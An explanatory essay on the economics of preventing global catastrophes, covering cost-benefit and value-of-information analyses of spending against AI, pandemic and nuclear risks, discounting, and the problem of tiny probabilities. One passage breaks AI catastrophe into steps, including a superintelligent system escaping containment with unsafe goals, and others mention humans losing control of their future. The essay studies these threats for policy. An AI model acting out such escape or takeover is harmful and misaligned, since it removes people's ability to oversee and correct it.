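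## Costs and benefits as the common scale

Critics of EPA's rankings wanted to compare measures for reducing risk instead of the hazards themselves. Hammitt noted that this also avoids much of the trouble over how to categorize hazards. For example, a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens saves the same number of lives whether an AI-designed virus counts under AI or under disease. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) applies the idea to global threats, where a large risk can still be a poor target for spending.

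Suppose hazard A has an expected loss of 1 million lives and hazard B has an expected loss of 100,000.

| Hazard | Expected loss (lives) | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |

Although A is ten times larger, B ranks first, but only for the next billion dollars. If that billion pays for the best measures against B, and another billion spent on B would remove only 0.5% of the remaining risk, saving 475 lives, then the second billion should go to A.

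Baum and Barrett compare spending a fixed budget to packing a knapsack, where several small items may be worth more than one bulky one. The value of measures that work against several hazards, such as food stockpiles, depends less on which of those hazards is most likely.

### The case for a $400 billion programme

American agencies routinely weigh costs against benefits when they regulate cars or air pollution, but they mostly haven't done so for catastrophic risks. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, considers the reasons more procedural than methodological. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply standard cost-benefit analysis to a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, counting only events that kill at least 5 billion people.

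They borrow Ord's probabilities for the next century: 10% for AI, about 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe kills five in every nine people, an American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

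Shulman and Thornley expect their programme to cost less than $400 billion and assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that would save an expected 181,500 lives.

To put a price on those lives, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate such figures from surveys and from the extra wages that dangerous jobs command. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, but Shulman and Thornley take the bottom of its range, $7 million. This makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a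 year:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The programme passes the cost-benefit test, even though the calculation excludes everyone outside the United States. At these values, it would break even if it cut the risk by 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic. With that cut, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

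Some of the inputs favour the programme. Ord's 10% estimate for AI includes outcomes that people survive, but the calculation treats every one as killing at least 5 billion people. It treats every full-scale nuclear war the same way, although Shulman himself expects fewer deaths than the cited estimate. However, the calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters.

The assumed reduction in risk has the least support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence. They judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. This thought experiment explains what the number means but gives little reason to believe it.

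### If the risk from AI is ten times lower

Replacing Ord's 10% estimate for AI with 1% lowers the combined risk to 8.8% per century, or 0.91% per decade. The benefit may not change, because it is calculated from the reduction in risk rather than the total risk. It would be smaller only if a lower total risk also meant that less risk could be removed.

| Assumption about the cut | Cut (percentage points) | Benefit | Exceeds $400 billion |
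|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 points | 0.1 | $646 billion | Yes |
| Shrinks in proportion to the total risk | 0.05 | $320 billion | No |
| Starts at 0.5 points and shrinks in proportion | 0.25 | $1.6 trillion | Yes |

A tenfold error about AI could therefore sink the cautious version of the argument but not the version Shulman and Thornley believe.

The total also covers hazards with very different costs. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which some $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion each is for nuclear war and AI. The next table uses the cautious values to calculate what share of each risk the spending would have to remove to pay for itself.

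| Hazard | Cost | Chance of catastrophe this decade | Share the money must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Ord's figure | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.15% |
| AI, ten times lower | $10 billion | 0.10% | 1.5% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.3% |
| Engineered pandemics | $300 billion | 0.30% | 15% |

With Ord's figure, AI spending has to remove the smallest share of its risk to be worthwhile. With the lower figure, it has to remove 1.5%, which is five times the share for nuclear war but still modest. Pandemic spending looks worst on this measure, but Shulman and Thornley defend it separately. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, and no comparable argument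 is available for AI.

### What better information is worth

Before spending $10 billion on AI safety, a government might pay researchers to find out which measures work. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) offers a way to calculate how much such research is worth. Barrett compares measures by how much each dollar lowers the yearly probability of a global catastrophe, without putting a price on lives.

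Research has value in this method if it leads to a better choice. The most a decision maker should pay for it is the amount at which doing the research and then acting gives the same risk reduction per dollar as acting at once:

value of research = (cost of best measure before research × cut after ÷ cut before) − cost of best measure after research

Suppose two AI safety measures cost $1 billion each. One would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and the other would do nothing, but nobody knows which is which. Picking one blindly gives an expected cut of 0.05 points. Research that identified the right one would double the expected cut to 0.1 points for the same $1 billion. At the blind rate, that cut would cost $2 billion, so the research would be worth up to $1 billion.

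Barrett's example compares tracking and deflecting asteroids with storing a year's food for all of humanity. Tracking works only against asteroids that telescopes can easily see, while stored food would also help after a nuclear war or an impact by a dark comet.

| Measure | Cost | Cut in yearly risk per $1 billion, impacts only | Cut per $1 billion, nuclear war included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid tracking and deflection | $7.5 billion | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 25 million |
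| Food for everyone | $1.8 trillion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million |

Adding nuclear war to the analysis reverses the order. It also makes the answer less certain, because Barrett allows the yearly chance of a catastrophic nuclear war to be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000. When he considered only impacts, asteroid tracking was more cost-effective in 99.9% of his simulations. When he included nuclear war, food was more cost-effective in 80%. Perfect information was worth about $400 million in the narrow analysis and $2 billion in the wider one. These figures are upper limits on the value of real research, which leaves some doubt. Barrett presents his inputs as illustrations, but the results support his advice to study several hazards together, because an analyst who looked only at asteroids would have confidently chosen the wrong measure.

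To apply the method to AI, analysts would need a range for the probability of catastrophe, a list of possible measures with their costs, and a range for how much each would lower the risk. Baum and Barrett suggest breaking the danger into steps. A superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe only if someone builds it, attempts to contain it fail, its goals are unsafe, and nothing deters it. Experts may find it easier to estimate a measure's effect on one step than on the whole risk.

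Barrett's example also assumes that the hazards are independent of one another, which suits asteroids better than AI. Baum and Barrett point out that an advanced AI system with safe goals might prevent other catastrophes. Delaying such a system could lower the risk from AI but leave the risk from pandemics higher than it would otherwise have been, so analysts would have to count both effects.

### Money values for lives

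Barrett avoids the value of a statistical life because he doubts that it applies to disasters on this scale. Someone who would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death usually could not pay $7 million to avoid certain death, so multiplying $7 million by the world's population does not show what people would pay to prevent extinction. This problem mostly does not affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because the change in risk they value is still small, though larger than those economists usually study. Their programme would cost about $1,200 per American and lower each person's risk of death by roughly 1 in 1,800. At their cautious values, that reduction is worth nearly $2,000 per person.

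Richard Posner, a judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, and assigned a lower value to each life because the probability of death was so small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, rejects this, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely its loss. The objection is sound as a rule for consistent accounting, but it matters less for AI than for accelerators because few published estimates of AI risk are that low.

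For AI misalignment, a more serious gap is that these values cover only deaths. If people lost control of their future but stayed alive, the calculated loss would be zero. Analysts could ask people what they would pay to avoid that outcome, but they couldn't infer the answer from wages or safety purchases.

### Discounting and future generations

A discount rate lowers the value of benefits that arrive later. At 7% a year, the 181,500 lives in Shulman and Thornley's example are worth $646 billion if the programme saves them in ten years, but only $43 billion if it saves them in fifty. At 3%, they are worth about $945 billion and $290 billion. A high rate therefore favours measures against whichever catastrophe might come soonest. Officials also disagree about the rules. Viscusi (2025) discusses a revision of the US government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis that President Trump later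 rescinded.

Over centuries, ordinary discount rates give results that almost nobody accepts. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister Andrew Leigh points out that a 5% rate makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. Shulman and Thornley avoid the dispute over discount rates by choosing a high rate and a short period. About 80% of the benefit they calculate goes to Americans already alive, so readers who give no weight to future people can still accept their conclusion.

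Leaving out future people changes the order of the hazards. Measured by deaths among people now alive, nuclear war is about half as large a risk as AI in Shulman and Thornley's figures. In Ord's table, which counts only the loss of humanity's potential, it is a hundredth as large. Shulman and Thornley accept that their approach would spend more on nuclear risk than a policy centred on future generations would, but they argue that voters would reject that policy because it would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Governments could still fund projects that mainly help future people, such as refuges for survivors, up to the amount citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

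*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (Tseng, Chen and Hwang, 2025) instead gives every generation equal weight. It reviews earlier benefit-cost studies and finds that most cover a single hazard, that models usually treat hazards as independent, and that economists still dispute the discount rate. It then models what the world would gain if all extinction risks that people wholly or partly cause were halved from 2026 to 2125. Over the range of risk that experts have suggested, the gain is 35 to 49 extra years of expected human survival, or 296 to 412 billion years of life.

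That gain is small, even though the model extends 1.6 million years ahead, because the risk returns to its old level in 2126. If the yearly risk is low, halving it prevents fewer extinctions but protects a longer future, and the two effects nearly cancel out. If the risk instead disappeared after 2125, the same century of effort would add about 55,000 years at the low end of the experts' range. The value of future generations therefore depends on how dangerous later centuries will be, which is even harder to forecast than the danger in this one.

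Treating catastrophes as independent, which Tseng and colleagues criticise, also affects estimates of what people would pay to avert them. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue, in work summarised by the American Economic Association, that people judge each possible catastrophe against the background of all the others. Protecting power grids could therefore change how much it is worth spending on asteroid defence. Cost-benefit ratios calculated one hazard at a time may rank the hazards wrongly even if each ratio is correct by itself.

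### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if extreme outcomes are likely enough, the expected loss from a catastrophe can grow without limit and outweigh everything else in the calculation. According to *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology*, William Nordhaus replied that by this reasoning, the world should pay $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid impact. He added that the same reasoning could justify similar spending on many other remote dangers, including runaway computers and alien invaders.

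Nordhaus's reply is a strong argument against spending unlimited sums on any disaster that someone can imagine. It is weaker against Shulman and Thornley, who put a finite value on lives and use probabilities of several percent. But a funder considering a single project must again work with tiny probabilities. Under Shulman and Thornley's method, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk is worth about $1.3 million before discounting. A $1 million research grant could therefore pass the test even if it reduced the risk by too little for any experiment to detect, and almost any grant could pass if its supporters were optimistic enough about its effect.

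### How much safety a dollar buys

For floods and other ordinary disasters, analysts can compare the cost of protective measures with the damage those measures prevented. Tseng and colleagues cite a review in which the median benefit was about four times the cost. Their own model is not linked to real measures against global catastrophes, and they leave that work to future studies.

Economic models of AI risk rely on assumptions where evidence is missing. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that even with a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. But this figure assumes that doing so would remove the danger completely, which no known measure would do.

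In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) allows for spending that reduces the risk without eliminating it. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

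The recommended spending appears to cost more than it is worth by Jones's own figures. At his value of $10 million per life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person. Ten years of the spending would cost about $134,000 per person at his average income figure. The equations seem to compare the cost of one year's spending with the effect of ten years' spending. Cheap safety research could still be worthwhile, since the first few billion dollars may achieve far more per dollar than spending an entire year's income would.

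Jones also varied his assumptions in 10 million simulations. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. It also falls to zero if the 1% risk in his main case is lowered to 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley's programme can still be worth its cost if AI risk is ten times lower, partly because they assume that a small budget buys a useful reduction in risk.

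More detailed models still need such assumptions. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, most of it early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Gan states that these figures come from judgments about risk and are not estimated probabilities. Companies can measure the services they give up by moving the computing power, but nobody has yet measured how much this lowers the chance of a catastrophe.
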